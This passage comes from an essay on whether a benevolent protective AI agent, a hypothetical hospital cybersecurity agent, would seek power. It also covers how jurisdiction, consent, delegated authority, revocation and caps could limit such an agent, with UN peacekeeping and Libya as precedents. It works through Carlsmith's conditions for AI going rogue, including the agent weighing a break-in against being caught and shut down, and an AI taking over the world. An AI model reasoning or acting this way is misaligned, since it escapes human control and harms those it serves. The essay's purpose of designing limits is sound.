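Thorstad's point therefore still holds for permitted steps, but only if the agent values something that its growing power damages and keeps track of the total damage. He is also mainly arguing about power on a much larger scale than a regional monopoly. He could accept that a benevolent agent might come to control two hundred hospitals and still deny that it would go on to disempower humanity.

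### Carlsmith's prerequisites

In an essay from the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes three sets of conditions that must hold before an AI would "go rogue", meaning seek power in problematic and unintended ways.

**Agency.** The AI has to make plans, act on them consistently, and consider plans that involve going rogue. The hospital agent meets the first two conditions if it does its job well. It might not meet the third, because an agent can do its job well without ever thinking of taking over an internet provider.

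**Motivation.** An AI has this reason to seek power only if it cares about results over a period long enough to gain power and then use it. A protective goal is about results by definition, but the period is easier to limit. A goal like "stop tonight's attack" leaves little time to gain power, while "keep the region's hospitals safe" has no end date. Carlsmith notes that an AI could acquire an unlimited time horizon by accident, for example if it understood "harmlessness" to include minimising harm in the distant future.

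**Incentives.** Going rogue has to look better to the AI than its best alternative. Besides the chance of success, Carlsmith considers four factors:

- *satisfaction*, or how much the AI likes its best option without going rogue;
- *ambition*, or how much it values the power it would gain;
- *inhibition*, or how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get that power;
- *failure aversion*, or how much it wants to avoid trying and failing.

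Suppose the hospital agent faces twenty attacks a year and stops twelve. With access to an internet provider's traffic, it would stop eighteen. If it tries to break in, it has an even chance of getting that access, but if it is caught, the authority will switch it off and it will stop none. Breaking in would therefore stop nine attacks on average, fewer than the twelve it stops now, so even an agent with no scruples would do better not to try. Now suppose it asks for access instead, which scruples would not prevent, and has an even chance of getting it. If it is refused, it still stops twelve, so asking stops fifteen on average.

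Asking openly for power isn't rogue behaviour in Carlsmith's sense if the authority intended the agent to make such requests. But many approved requests can together give the agent a position that nobody intended it to have. Two of Carlsmith's four factors, inhibition and failure aversion, do little to prevent this, so the designer has to rely on limiting the other two, dissatisfaction and ambition. A protective agent is dissatisfied while attacks continue, and the prospect of stopping them increases its ambition.

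The balance also changes as an agent becomes more capable. If the break-in were 95 per cent likely to succeed, it would stop about seventeen attacks on average, and the agent's scruples would be the only reason against it. Carlsmith describes the extreme case, an AI that can take over the world easily and in many different ways. It hardly needs to worry about failure, and it can probably find a route that its inhibitions allow, so any advantage it sees in having taken over would be enough. A benevolent AI would see an advantage wherever people were still suffering.

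### When benevolence helps and when it doesn't

Benevolence raises the incentive to seek power most when great power is within reach and the agent finds the present world intolerable. Tarsney argues that near-absolute power would tempt most agents that maximise expected value, unless they can already expect very good results without it or would lose a lot by seeking it. An agent that wants to end all preventable harm can rarely expect very good results without such power. The incentive also rises if the agent treats people's control over their own lives as a means to their welfare, or believes that nobody else can protect them.

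Competition can make power-seeking more or less likely. Tarsney thinks the general usefulness of power may predict little about agents in a world like today's, where nobody can hope for absolute power and seeking it is very risky. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that states will demand AI that serves their own interests, and that systems that don't prioritise power will probably lose influence to those that do. This could lead to catastrophe even if the AI is aligned. A benevolent agent that expects less scrupulous rivals to take its place has the same reason to expand as Hobbes's modest people.

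Benevolence lowers the incentive to seek power when the agent values people's control over their own affairs for its own sake and counts the gradual loss of that control as harm. The incentive is also weaker if the agent's task has a level of success that is good enough, and if other capable protectors exist, so that stepping aside doesn't leave victims unprotected. The authority can create some of these conditions. If it sets the target at restoring any hospital's records within a day and keeps a second supplier ready to take over, even an agent that cares deeply about patients has much less reason to hold on to its contracts.

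## Limiting a protector by jurisdiction, consent and delegated authority

A modest target and a second supplier reduce what the hospital agent would gain from more power. The health authority can also restrict the agent directly. It can set a jurisdiction that defines whom the agent protects and from what, require the consent of the people the agent affects, and limit the agent to the authority that someone has delegated to it. Human protectors have long worked under limits like these, but an agent can comply with each one and still gain more power than it was meant to allow.

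### Jurisdiction

A jurisdiction can limit whom an agent protects, where, from which harms and for how long. The hospital agent may protect only its forty hospitals, and only from ransomware, but its task has no end date. Without the limit on harms, it could start protecting the hospitals from fire, fraud and bad management. It could also pursue ransomware on every computer in the world if it weren't limited to those hospitals.

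*Designing robots that do no harm* (Hutler, Rieder and colleagues, 2023) argues that even a robot told only to avoid harm needs a "sphere of responsibility". For example, a robot that cares for an elderly person and can't climb stairs isn't responsible for preventing a fall on the second floor, but it may be responsible for calling an ambulance if it can tell that someone has fallen. The paper bases the sphere on the robot's abilities as well as its task. That works for a robot with fixed abilities, but the hospital agent can acquire new ones. If its responsibilities grew with its abilities, each new login would bring new duties, so the authority should define the sphere by the task.

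The obvious objection is that a patient just outside a protector's jurisdiction matters as much as one inside it. In *Second Treatise of Government* (1690), the English philosopher John Locke held that all people belong to one natural community. He thought they would never have needed to split into "smaller and divided associations" if some of them weren't corrupt. If borders are only a practical device, it seems wrong for an agent to ignore a dying patient because the hospital is on the other side of one.

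The best defense of limiting a protector's jurisdiction is that it divides up the work without implying that some victims matter more than others. In a school fire, each teacher leads out her own class, though she doesn't think her pupils matter more than the rest. If every teacher ran to the child in most danger, nobody would be counting the other children. Two protective agents at one hospital could also interfere with each other, for example if one disconnected a server while the other was restoring files to it. Dividing the work also limits the harm from mistakes, since a faulty update to one region's agent would reach forty hospitals instead of four thousand.

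This reply assumes that somebody is looking after the people on the other side. A teacher who finds a child alone in the corridor should take him with her, whatever class he is in. The agent's nearest equivalent is the robot's call for an ambulance. The agent can warn the hospital across the border and tell the authority that nobody is protecting that hospital, neither of which gives it new control over anyone. Sometimes a warning won't be enough, and patients will suffer because of where the agent's jurisdiction ends. The two regions' governments can then decide whether to change that limit. Hutler and colleagues likewise think that society, through its democratic institutions, should decide which trade-offs a robot may make.

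An agent can also cause harm outside its jurisdiction that the authority overseeing it doesn't notice. Suppose gangs used to attack the region twenty times a year, but now make ten of those attacks on neighbouring regions because the agent has made this one a harder target. An authority that counts only the attacks in its own region would think the agent had prevented ten.

An agent that wanted a wider jurisdiction would have many permitted ways to get one. It could sign up more hospitals, or describe their suppliers' networks as part of the hospitals' defences. It could point out that ransomware often starts with a deceptive email, and so take on email, then staff training, then decisions about which staff are careful enough to have a login. Each argument would be partly true. The authority therefore has to keep the power to interpret the jurisdiction as well as to change it.

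### Consent

Consent also limits a protector, because the people a protector affects can refuse. Thorburn (2008), in *Justifications, Powers, and Authority*, explains that consent matters in criminal law because it lets people use their bodies and property for things they can do only with others' help. A surgeon who operates with your consent, for example, is carrying out your wishes. But your consent covers only your own affairs, so someone who wants power over another person's affairs needs some other justification.

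A hospital director can therefore let the agent run the hospital's firewall, but she can't let it into the billing firm's network, because that isn't hers. It is less clear what she can agree to on behalf of her patients, whose scans may arrive late when the agent disconnects a server.

The forty hospitals could consent one by one, or they could vote and let the majority bind everyone. Locke thought that people join a political society only by their own consent, but that once they have joined, the majority's consent to a tax counts as theirs. Collective consent is useful when one refusal would endanger everybody, as it might if all forty hospitals shared a records system. It also makes it easier for an agent to expand its authority, because it has to persuade only twenty-one directors instead of forty, and can then act as protector of the other nineteen hospitals against their wishes.

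Consent limits an agent much better if people can withdraw it. Locke's rule would suit protectors badly because it doesn't let people withdraw express consent. He thought that a person who merely lives in a country or travels on its roads consents tacitly to its laws and is free of them on leaving, but that someone who expressly joins is bound for good unless the government dissolves or formally releases them. Under that rule, a hospital that signed a contract with the agent could not leave by its own choice. The hospital's directors need that choice because they will learn most of what they know about the agent after they sign.

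Some people can't consent. The law often gives power over their affairs to a fiduciary, such as a parent or doctor, who must use it only for that person's benefit. The hospital agent would make a poor fiduciary for an unconscious patient, because it serves everyone in forty hospitals and may have reason to delay her scan for the sake of the others. Her doctor should speak for her. Hutler and colleagues also doubt that a robot should judge whether a patient is competent to decide. If the agent could make that judgment, it could override a director who refused it by judging the director too badly informed to decide, and a refusal can always be made to look badly informed.

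#### When one person's protection needs another's cooperation

The hardest case is a protector that can help one person only by overriding someone else. Suppose the billing firm refuses to share its logs, but all forty hospitals want the agent to have them. The hospitals can't give the agent a right to the logs, however many of them agree, because none of them owns the logs.

The hospitals can still block the firm's connection, find another firm, or ask a court or regulator for help if they think the law should force the firm to cooperate. The draft paper *Who has the power to enforce private rights* argues that clear injustices are everyone's business, but that when it is arguable whether someone has been unjust, enforcement should begin only at the victim's request, because the people involved should be free to settle the matter. A ransomware attack is a clear injustice, but whether the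 billing firm has neglected its contract may be arguable, and a hospital might prefer a discount to a lawsuit. The agent shouldn't pursue the firm on the hospital's behalf unless the hospital asks it to.

Even these modest choices become coercive when one agent makes them for everybody. The firm loses only one customer if a single hospital stops using it, but if an agent that handles purchasing rules for two hundred hospitals recommends that they deal only with firms that share their logs, the firm must comply or close. This is coercive even though every hospital has a right to choose its suppliers, nobody has made a threat, and the firm is formally free to refuse.

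#### What consent is worth to people who depend on the agent

The same thing can happen to the hospitals. Suppose that in the first year a hospital can stop using the agent without any disruption. Its director will cancel if a better option appears, so a renewal is good evidence that the agent serves the hospital well. By the tenth year the hospital has no technicians of its own, and leaving would cause 30 units of disruption. If the agent is now 2 units a year worse than a rival, the director would lose 20 units over the next decade by staying and 30 by leaving. She renews even though the rival is better, so her renewal is no longer good evidence that the agent serves the hospital well.

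Similarly, Locke says a father can't bind his son to a government but can attach conditions to his land, so the son has to join the same commonwealth to inherit it. Each son consents separately when he comes of age, so people hardly notice that anyone has consented. A director who takes over a hospital in the agent's eighth year is in much the same position. She never agreed to the arrangement, but the hospital can't run without it.

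A hospital director's consent can still count when her hospital depends on the agent. She might have chosen the agent anyway, and people depend on electricity companies without being wronged by them. But an authority shouldn't count renewals as proof of approval. The authority could ask each hospital to run without the agent for one quiet weekend a year. If a hospital can't, its next renewal will show very little about what its director wants.

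### Delegated authority

Locke began from the view that protecting people is everyone's business. His argument has three steps:

1. The law of nature forbids people to harm one another's life, health, liberty or possessions.
2. This law would be useless if nobody could enforce it.
3. People are naturally equal, so if anyone may enforce it, everyone may.

Locke thought that any person has by nature the power to punish wrongs. He knew this would sound strange, and defended it by pointing out that the king may punish a foreigner for a crime in England, even though the foreigner never agreed to English law. Locke thought this made sense only if the king was using a power that everyone already has. He limited that power to what is needed for reparation and restraint.

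Locke thought people would want to give up their natural power to punish because they favour themselves and their friends, and punish too harshly when they are angry. When they form a government, they hand over this power completely. They let the law regulate their other natural power, to do what they think fit to preserve themselves and others. On this account, a protector in a country with a working government needs authority from that government to punish anyone, and must protect people within its laws.

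On Locke's account, a government might decide to act against a gang abroad, but a hospital or its agent may not decide this alone. Although he thought that separate communities are still in a state of nature towards one another, he also held that the public as a whole manages its members' disputes with outsiders.

#### Kant's objection to private enforcement

Locke's worry about bias doesn't rule out an unbiased enforcer, which some people may expect an AI to be. Kant's objection applies even to a perfectly fair enforcer. Ripstein (2009) explains in *Three Defects in the State of Nature* that the problem would exist "no matter how good and right-loving human beings might be". Two neighbours can disagree in good faith about where the boundary between their gardens runs, and neither has to accept the other as judge. If one enforces his own view, he makes the other's rights depend on his judgment,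 even if he is correct.

Kant's solution is a set of public institutions that act in everyone's name. A legislature makes the rules, an executive enforces them, and courts settle particular disputes. A high court can make mistakes, but its decision is final because the public has authorised it to decide. A private association can't acquire this authority by growing, because it has only the powers its members transfer to it.

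If Kant is right, accuracy doesn't entitle the hospital agent to rule on other people's rights. Suppose the agent judges 99 per cent of its disputes with suppliers correctly, and the suppliers judge 90 per cent correctly. A court would have good reason to listen to the agent, but the agent still wouldn't have a court's authority. If it wrote the list of suspicious behaviour, cut off the firms that matched it and then heard their appeals, it would also be acting as legislature, executive and court.

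Kant allowed a partial exception for self-defence. You may push an attacker away without waiting for permission, and you may hold on to whatever is in your hands. Where there are courts, a judge can later find that you were the aggressor. Blocking an attack at a hospital's own firewall is a little like holding on to what is in your hands, but disabling a laptop in another country isn't. The comparison is loose because a network isn't a body, but it supports the same distinction between defensive and offensive tools that Jervis drew for other reasons.

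Critics can ask what happens to victims who have no working government. Kant argued that people who can't avoid one another may force each other to enter a lawful condition together. Giving a protective agent this idea would be dangerous, because the agent might try to found a government for everyone's benefit wherever it thought the existing one had failed.

#### Acting for the public in an emergency

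Thorburn thinks that ordinary people who justifiably use force against others, as in self-defence or a citizen's arrest, act as temporary public officials of the lowest rank. They may decide for themselves only when they can't get help from a real official. A police officer is in a similar position when she arrests someone without a warrant because there is no time to ask a justice of the peace. Good results aren't enough to justify the act. A prison officer who punishes someone before the court has passed sentence is a vigilante, even if the court would have chosen the same punishment.

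John Gardner, a legal philosopher whose views Thorburn criticises, rejects this account in *Justification under Authority* (2015). He denies that a justification is a kind of authority and that private citizens in these cases act as officials. Thorburn describes him as holding that people act justifiably when the reasons for the act outweigh the reasons against it and they act for the right reasons. Gardner's view may fit our ordinary moral judgments better, but a designer still has good grounds to build Thorburn's rule into an agent, because an agent that may act whenever it judges its reasons strong enough must be trusted to weigh them correctly.

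Thorburn's rule has a loophole for fast machines. If an attack takes four minutes, the agent can nearly always say it had no time to find an official. It could even create the emergency by investigating a gang for a week and reporting it only when the attack began. The authority can close most of this loophole by keeping someone on call, requiring early reports, and deciding in advance what the agent may do when nobody answers.

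### How much a delegate can hold

A delegate's authority comes from its principal, the person or body it acts for. Locke concluded that nobody can transfer more power than they have. Kant makes a similar point about property in *Science of Right*. If I buy a stolen horse, I don't get ownership from the thief, who never had it. A court may let me keep the horse if I bought it properly at a public market, but this is because the law protects markets, and the true owner still has a claim against the seller. Likewise, a hospital that may not enter the billing firm's network can't authorise the agent to enter it, and neither can an employee who gives the agent a password without the firm's permission.

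Locke also thought that a legislature may not pass its lawmaking power to anyone else, since the people gave it power to make laws and not "to make legislators". Software designers usually let an agent delegate part of its work, as long as each delegation passes on less authority. *Bounded Agents* (2026) gives a helper agent only the permissions that the delegating agent has and the helper's role requires. If the hospital agent may read logs and block addresses, and its helper's role is to read logs and write reports, the helper may only read logs.

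Money needs an extra rule because grants that each fit within an agent's budget can together exceed it. For example, an agent with $10,000 left could promise $4,000 to each of three helpers, a total of $12,000. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) limits each helper to what remains of the budget, so if the system subtracts each grant as it is made, the third helper can have only $2,000. Without such rules, an agent's effective permissions can become broader or longer-lasting than anyone intended, which *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls "authority drift".

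The main weakness of these rules is that they compare a delegate with one principal at a time. An agent that serves two hundred hospitals can shut down all their networks, while each hospital can shut down only its own. The agent has more power than any of its principals, although each gave it power over only one network. Locke understood the danger of collecting power in this way, and thought it much worse to live under the arbitrary power of one man who commands 100,000 others than under that of 100,000 men who each act alone.

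#### Taking authority back

Locke regarded rulers as trustees, and thought that whoever appoints a trustee must keep the power to dismiss him. In his view, people who give a legislature power without a time limit can't take it back while that government lasts, unless it forfeits the power by misconduct. If they set a time limit, the power returns to them when the limit expires. An expiry date therefore lets people recover power without having to prove that the delegate did anything wrong. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) gives the example of Alice, who lets an agent trade up to $50,000 between two set times. Her permission lapses at the second time, and she can cancel it earlier if the agent misbehaves.

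If people can't effectively revoke a delegation, it begins to look like a transfer of authority. *Delegation Rights* (2026) would require that cancelling a delegation disable the agent's active credentials, stop any automated actions already under way and, where the rules call for it, delete data. The user should also be able to dismiss the agent without closing the underlying account.

An agent with many principals is harder to dismiss. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system in which people keep access to a shared agent as long as one independent grant of authority remains valid. This makes sense when one hospital leaves and the others want to stay. But if the hospital agent's permissions worked the same way, it could keep operating under two hundred separate contracts after the health authority had dismissed it. The authority would need the power to end all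 the contracts together, and a second supplier ready to take over.

### Whether it is enough to limit actions

A limit can apply to what an agent does, to what it aims at, or to how much power it has in total.

| Limit | Does it cap actions? | Does it cap aims? | Does it cap total power? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jurisdiction | Yes, outside the line | Only if the line is part of the goal | Partly, if the agent can't move the line |
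| Consent | Yes, towards people who refuse | Only if the goal is to protect the willing | No, because any number of people may agree |
| Delegated authority | Yes, beyond what the principal may do | No | Only with a ceiling across all principals |

An agent has much more reason to expand its jurisdiction when the limit is a separate rule than when it is part of the agent's goal. Suppose the goal is to reduce ransomware everywhere, and a separate rule confines the agent to forty hospitals. The rule is an obstacle to the goal, so the agent has a reason to get it changed. If the goal is only to protect those forty hospitals, attacks elsewhere matter to the agent only when they affect the forty. It may still want access to a supplier, but it has no direct reason to recruit a forty-first hospital.

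Limits on actions may be enough for a short task. An agent usually has to do something to gain power, so a designer could forbid it to sign contracts, collect passwords or rent more machines. Such rules are easier to check than an agent's aims, and an agent that obeys them arguably wrongs nobody.

Limits on actions are not enough over a longer period. The agent could still grow from forty hospitals to two hundred without breaking any of the three limits if the authority extended the jurisdiction each time, every director consented and no hospital handed over more authority than it had. A ban on new contracts would prevent this, but the designer has to anticipate every way the agent could expand. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) notes that constraining everything an agent might do is difficult, and that constraining the resources it can reach is more practical.

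The agent's power can also grow when it does nothing. For example, a rival supplier may go bankrupt, or hospitals may lay off their technicians to save money. Rules about the agent's conduct can't prevent this because the agent hasn't acted. Only a limit on the power it ends up holding would apply.

A cap on total power also has problems. Nobody can measure power in the units the contest model uses, so the authority would have to count things like administrator rights, computing power and the number of hospitals that couldn't cope without the agent. An agent could stay under the limit on each of these and still gain influence over the directors who listen to it. *Bounded Agents* sets ceilings on several totals, including irreversible effects and computing costs, and the agent can't renegotiate them. But the ceilings apply to a single session, so an agent that started a new session every day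 could still gain power over the years.

The cap will sometimes hurt people too. If the agent may serve only sixty hospitals, the sixty-first may lose its files because the agent had to turn it away. The authority should therefore be able to raise the cap after looking at the case. It could also let the agent take on the new hospital if the agent first hands one of its current hospitals back to that hospital's own technicians. The region would then regularly find out whether a hospital can still manage without the agent.

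## How limited mandates to protect civilians have worked

Since 1999, the United Nations has sent peacekeepers to protect civilians within a set area, usually with the host government's consent, and on authority that the Security Council grants for a fixed term. In Libya in 2011, the Council approved a looser mandate. These cases show two ways a limited mandate can go wrong.

### A permission with four limits

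In October 1999 the UN Security Council, in *Security Council resolution 1270 (1999) on the situation in Sierra Leone*, set up a mission to help carry out a peace agreement between the government and rebel forces. Most of the mission's tasks concerned the agreement, such as disarming fighters and monitoring the ceasefire. In a later paragraph, the Council added that the mission "may" take action to protect civilians, with four limits:

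- The civilians had to be "under imminent threat of physical violence".
- The mission had to act within its capabilities.
- It had to act within the areas where it had deployed.
- It had to take into account the responsibilities of Sierra Leone's government and of ECOMOG, a West African force already in the country.

The Council also capped the force at 6,000 military personnel, gave it an initial six months and asked for a report every 45 days. In May 2000 rebels took about 500 peacekeepers hostage, and by March 2001 the Council had raised the cap to 17,500. The mission stayed until the end of 2005. The Council, not the mission, decided on each increase and extension. But if a protector is only obliged to do what it is capable of, anyone who wants more protection has a reason to make it more capable.

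### What missions did during attacks

In *Evaluation of the implementation and results of protection of civilians mandates* (2014), the UN Office of Internal Oversight Services examined eight missions told to protect civilians. The evaluators held 170 interviews, sent each mission a questionnaire and counted 507 attacks on civilians in the Secretary-General's reports to the Security Council from 2010 to 2013. Missions reported responding immediately to 101 of these attacks (20 per cent), meaning that they intervened politically or militarily during the attack. The rate was 68 per cent in Abyei, which Sudan and South Sudan both claim, and under 10 per cent in Haiti and South Sudan.

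The ten deadliest attacks killed more than 2,200 people in South Sudan, Darfur and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and the missions reported doing nothing until after each attack. In most of the 507 incidents, peacekeepers did not reach the place in time. Even when present, they almost never used force to protect civilians. Only four missions told the UN Office of Internal Oversight Services that they had ever fired a warning shot, and only three that they had ever fired with lethal intent.

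A show of force could work. In December 2011 about 8,000 armed young men approached the South Sudanese town of Pibor after destroying the neighbouring town. The mission moved armoured vehicles into position to support the national army, and the attackers withdrew. The evaluators described such cases as rare.

The UN's peacekeeping department replied that this was too narrow a view of military protection. It said the view left out work such as escorting civilians to safety and gave too little weight to political solutions. The UN Office of Internal Oversight Services printed the department's comments with the evaluation.

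A response rate also can't measure prevention, because an attack that a nearby base deters never becomes an incident. Suppose armed groups would carry out 1,000 attacks without a mission. If the mission's presence deters 600 and it responds to 80 of the remaining 400, its response rate is 20 per cent, even though it has prevented more than half of the attacks. The evaluators thought deterrence had prevented a great deal of violence, but they couldn't quantify how much.

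### Whether peacekeepers save lives anyway

Statistical studies try to estimate that number by comparing conflicts with more and fewer peacekeepers. *United Nations Peacekeeping and Civilian Protection in Civil War* (Hultman, Kathman and Shannon, 2013) compared monthly figures on UN personnel with civilian deaths in African conflicts from 1991 to 2008. Armed groups killed far fewer civilians where the UN had deployed several thousand soldiers and several hundred police, so the result is little evidence that a token force would help. UN observers had the opposite effect, with more observers associated with more killing, according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's summary of the study in *Do UN Peacekeepers Stop Atrocities*.

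These comparisons are hard to interpret because the UN chooses where to send people. The figures will understate how much good troops do if the UN sends them to the worst wars, and overstate it if the UN sends them where the fighting is already dying down. The finding about observers might mean that watching without being able to intervene makes things worse, or only that the UN sends observers to different kinds of conflict. Scholars are still divided on whether peacekeeping reduces deliberate killing, according to *The Efficacy of UN Peacekeeping in Reducing Violence against Civilians*. In a later post, *UN Peacekeeping and Violence in Civil Wars*, Hultman, Kathman and Shannon argued that even the heavy violence in South Sudan might have been worse without the UN.

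The two bodies of evidence are compatible, because a mission can save many lives by being present and still fail to protect most of the people who are attacked. But the statistical result is a problem for anyone who wants to keep a protector small. If the number of armed personnel matters more than how often they fire, a protector has a reason to want strength it will rarely use.

### Why the missions held back

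The Council had authorised force in all of these mandates. The evaluators interpreted this as legally requiring missions to use force, within their capabilities, when civilians were in imminent danger. Many of the countries that supplied the soldiers disagreed, and some held that peacekeepers were justified in using force only to defend themselves.

The countries that supplied troops also kept some control over them. Interviewees told the UN Office of Internal Oversight Services that some governments attached "national caveats" that in effect ruled out force. Commanders routinely asked their own capitals for advice when the mission gave an order, and they followed the advice even if it contradicted the order. Missions left these refusals to follow orders out of their routine reports to headquarters, so nobody could raise them with the governments concerned. The peacekeeping department disputed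 this and called problems of command "exceedingly rare".

Missions could also use each limit in their mandates as an excuse not to act. In November 2012 the M23 rebels took the Congolese city of Goma while UN troops were there. UN leaders argued that the mission could act only in support of the Congolese army, which had fled. But the mission also had a general mandate to protect civilians, which its leaders chose not to invoke. Missions could just as easily cite the limit on capabilities, because each judged its own strength. Some had decided they were too weak for force to be a realistic option.

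Individual soldiers feared court martial, loss of pay and even prosecution by the International Criminal Court if they used too much force. One interviewee said, "There are penalties for action, but no penalties for inaction." The line spread widely in policy discussions, according to the International Peace Institute's *OIOS Factsheet* (2020).

The evaluators wanted missions to report every refused order to headquarters. In their draft, they also proposed that headquarters regularly report the outcomes to the Security Council. The department objected, and in the final version the Secretary-General "may consider" telling the Council about serious cases. A 2017 review again found the risk of non-response to be a central issue, and the UN Office of Internal Oversight Services' *Inspection of the performance of missions’ operational responses to Protection of Civilians* (2018) then returned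 to the subject.

Even missions that were too timid in protecting civilians expanded in other ways. By 2014, protection had come to include criminal violence and land disputes, and it made up most of what missions did. Temporary bases became permanent because aid workers valued them and opposed closing them, which left troops spread too thinly to respond to much. Some protection mandates had been running for 13 years, and the Security Council had never removed one from a mission that was still running.

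### Libya and the Responsibility to Protect

Peacekeepers depend on the host government, so they are poorly placed to protect civilians from it. The Responsibility to Protect is a principle meant partly for cases where the government is the threat. At the UN's World Summit in 2005, governments accepted that every state must protect its people from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. They also said they were ready to act together through the Security Council, case by case, when peaceful means were inadequate and a state was manifestly failing to protect its people.

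In March 2011 Muammar Gaddafi's forces were closing in on Benghazi, the main city held by rebels against his rule. The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1973 by ten votes to none, with five abstentions. The resolution let states take "all necessary measures" to protect civilians and populated areas under threat of attack, but excluded "a foreign occupation force of any form" (United Nations, *Security Council Approves ‘No-Fly Zone’ over Libya*, 2011). States had to notify the Secretary-General before they acted and report their measures immediately. The Council set no end date and did not define success.

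Some Council members saw gaps in the resolution at the time. Russia's ambassador complained that nobody had said who would enforce it or what the limits of the engagement would be. India's ambassador pointed out that the Council had little clear information, and Brazil's feared "causing more harm than good" to the civilians the Council meant to protect. The French foreign minister, who introduced the text, thought that perhaps only hours remained to act.

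Coalition aircraft stopped the advance on Benghazi within days, but the air campaign, which NATO soon took over, lasted seven months. In April the American, British and French leaders wrote that their mandate was not to remove Gaddafi by force, and that they couldn't imagine a future for Libya with him in power. Rebels took the capital in August with NATO aircraft overhead, and in October they captured and killed him.

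Lord Richards, who led Britain's armed forces during the Libya campaign, later told the House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee (*Oral evidence*) that protecting civilians may have been the whole aim at first. But "one thing morphed almost ineluctably into the other", he said, as people realised that protecting civilians almost certainly meant confronting Gaddafi and his regime.

The Foreign Affairs Committee's report of September 2016 criticised the British government for letting a mission to protect civilians in Libya grow into a policy of regime change. The Daily Monitor's *British government defends its role in Libya campaign* reported the committee's finding that British strategy rested on "erroneous assumptions and an incomplete understanding of the evidence". The committee also found that ministers had selectively taken Gaddafi's threats at face value. The government denied pursuing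 regime change and replied that Gaddafi had the means and motive to carry out his threats, and that the action had "undoubtedly" saved lives. In the committee's *Government 'unwilling' to learn the lessons of Libya interventions* (2016), its chair, Crispin Blunt, accepted that a wish to protect civilians had driven the policy at first, but did not accept that the government had understood what would follow, including the collapse of the Libyan state.

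Richards's explanation is a serious defence. Gaddafi's army was the threat, and after it left Benghazi it went on shelling the besieged city of Misrata. Civilians remained under threat of attack as long as the army could reach any town, so the wording of the resolution set no natural stopping point short of a ceasefire or Gaddafi's defeat. The African Union proposed a ceasefire in April, but the rebels refused because it would have left him in power, so nobody can know whether it would have held.

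Almost any protector facing a determined enemy could use this defence. Stopping a particular attack is a limited job, but making sure the attacker can never try again requires control over who governs. That is closer to preventive war, and it did not require bad faith or a desire for conquest. The defence also leaves out the people who suffered in the disorder after Gaddafi fell. A count of the lives saved in 2011 is incomplete without them, and nobody has a reliable figure for either group.

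### Brazil's proposal

Brazil's president, Dilma Rousseff, raised the problem at the UN that autumn. *Brazil´s Responsibility while Protecting* quotes her complaint that people talk a lot about the responsibility to protect, "yet we hear little about responsibility while protecting". In November Brazil's ambassador, Maria Luiza Viotti, who had explained the country's abstention in March, presented a note proposing what this responsibility should involve. States should use force only after peaceful means had failed, do less harm than they prevented, and stay within the letter of the mandate. The Council should also monitor how states interpreted its resolutions while carrying them out.

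Western governments worried that requiring a fixed sequence of peaceful steps would delay help until it was too late, and Brazil later softened that requirement. Brazil soon stopped pressing the proposal, which led to no formal procedure. The monitoring idea deserved more attention than it got. Under Buchanan and Keohane's scheme, described earlier, reviewers judge an operation after it ends, which would have been too late to keep the Libyan campaign within its original aim.

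When an intervention exceeds its mandate, it can also make the next group of victims harder to protect. When Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution on Syria in October 2011, its ambassador said the Council couldn't consider Syria separately from what had happened in Libya.

### Which features went with which failure

| Feature | Peacekeeping missions, 2010–2013 | Libya, 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| The government's position | A host whose consent the mission needed | The attacker |
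| Risk to the protectors | Soldiers on the ground, often outnumbered | Mostly aircrew, at little risk |
| Who could hold back force | Mission leaders, contributing governments, the host | Mainly the states using it |
| When authority ended | At a set date, unless the Council renewed it | When the Council voted to end it |
| Usual failure | Too little protection | An aim wider than the mandate |

In Libya, the rules for ending the authorisation may have mattered more than the wording about which means were allowed. A peacekeeping mandate lapses unless the Security Council renews it, but the Libyan authorisation continued until the Council voted to end it. Britain, France and the United States could each veto that vote, so states that objected to how the campaign had changed could not withdraw the authorisation without their consent.

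The ban on occupation was the resolution's firmest limit, and the coalition sent no occupying army. But the ban did not limit the coalition's aims, and it probably made the coalition more dependent on the rebels, who had the only friendly ground forces and wanted to remove Gaddafi.

These comparisons can't show which feature was responsible for the results, because the features occurred together and Libya was a single case. The closest to a test was in Congo, where in 2013 the Council authorised a new brigade to carry out "targeted offensive operations". The mission gave the M23 an ultimatum and then fought the group, which surrendered that year. The UN Office of Internal Oversight Services concluded that a clear mandate was the most important influence on whether a mission would use force. The Congo case doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because the clearer mandate came with new troops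 from countries willing to fight. Aid workers feared that people would begin to mistake them for a party to the war.

### From soldiers to programs

The 20 per cent figure can't be used to predict how an AI agent would act. Peacekeepers held back largely because they could be killed and their governments didn't want that. The hospital agent has neither reason to hold back. In that respect it is more like the aircraft over Libya than the patrols in Darfur, so the human record may overstate how restrained AI agents would be.

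Other causes would also apply to the agent because they don't depend on having a body. If the health authority penalises the agent for every wrongly disconnected machine but never for a missed attack, it will train the same caution that the interviewee described. If the agent judges its own capabilities, it can claim it is too weak to act. If it must defer to a hospital's technicians, it can do nothing when they have gone home.

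The drift seen in Libya could also happen with an agent. The coalition governments had opinions about who should rule Libya before they intervened, and an agent might have no such preference, but Richards's account doesn't depend on one. A protector has reason enough to go after the source of a threat if the threat keeps returning, the mandate has no stated end, and nobody can withdraw the protector's authority. For the hospital agent, the source might be a gang, then the company that rents the gang its servers, then whoever declines to shut that company down.

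## Writing a limited protective mandate for an AI agent

Unless its instructions set a limit, the hospital agent could pursue a threat to its source, as the coalition in Libya did. To write those instructions, the health authority can draw on OpenAI's published rules on what its models may aim at and how far they may act alone, and on a procedure that a group of researchers designed for agents that report wrongdoing.

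### What OpenAI tells its models not to pursue

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. It ranks instructions by authority. Root rules, which come only from OpenAI, override instructions from developers, and those override requests from users.

The 27 October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) includes a root rule headed "No other objectives". A model may pursue only the goals that its instructions entail, and must not add others such as evading shutdown, accumulating computing power or credentials, or "acting as an enforcer of laws or morality". For example, a model that finds signs of fraud while sorting a company's invoices must not call the police on its own initiative. OpenAI does some enforcement itself by monitoring for violations of its usage policies, and after human review it may refer an imminent threat of serious physical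 harm to law enforcement.

OpenAI says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". If it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, it would be deciding moral questions for everyone who uses them.

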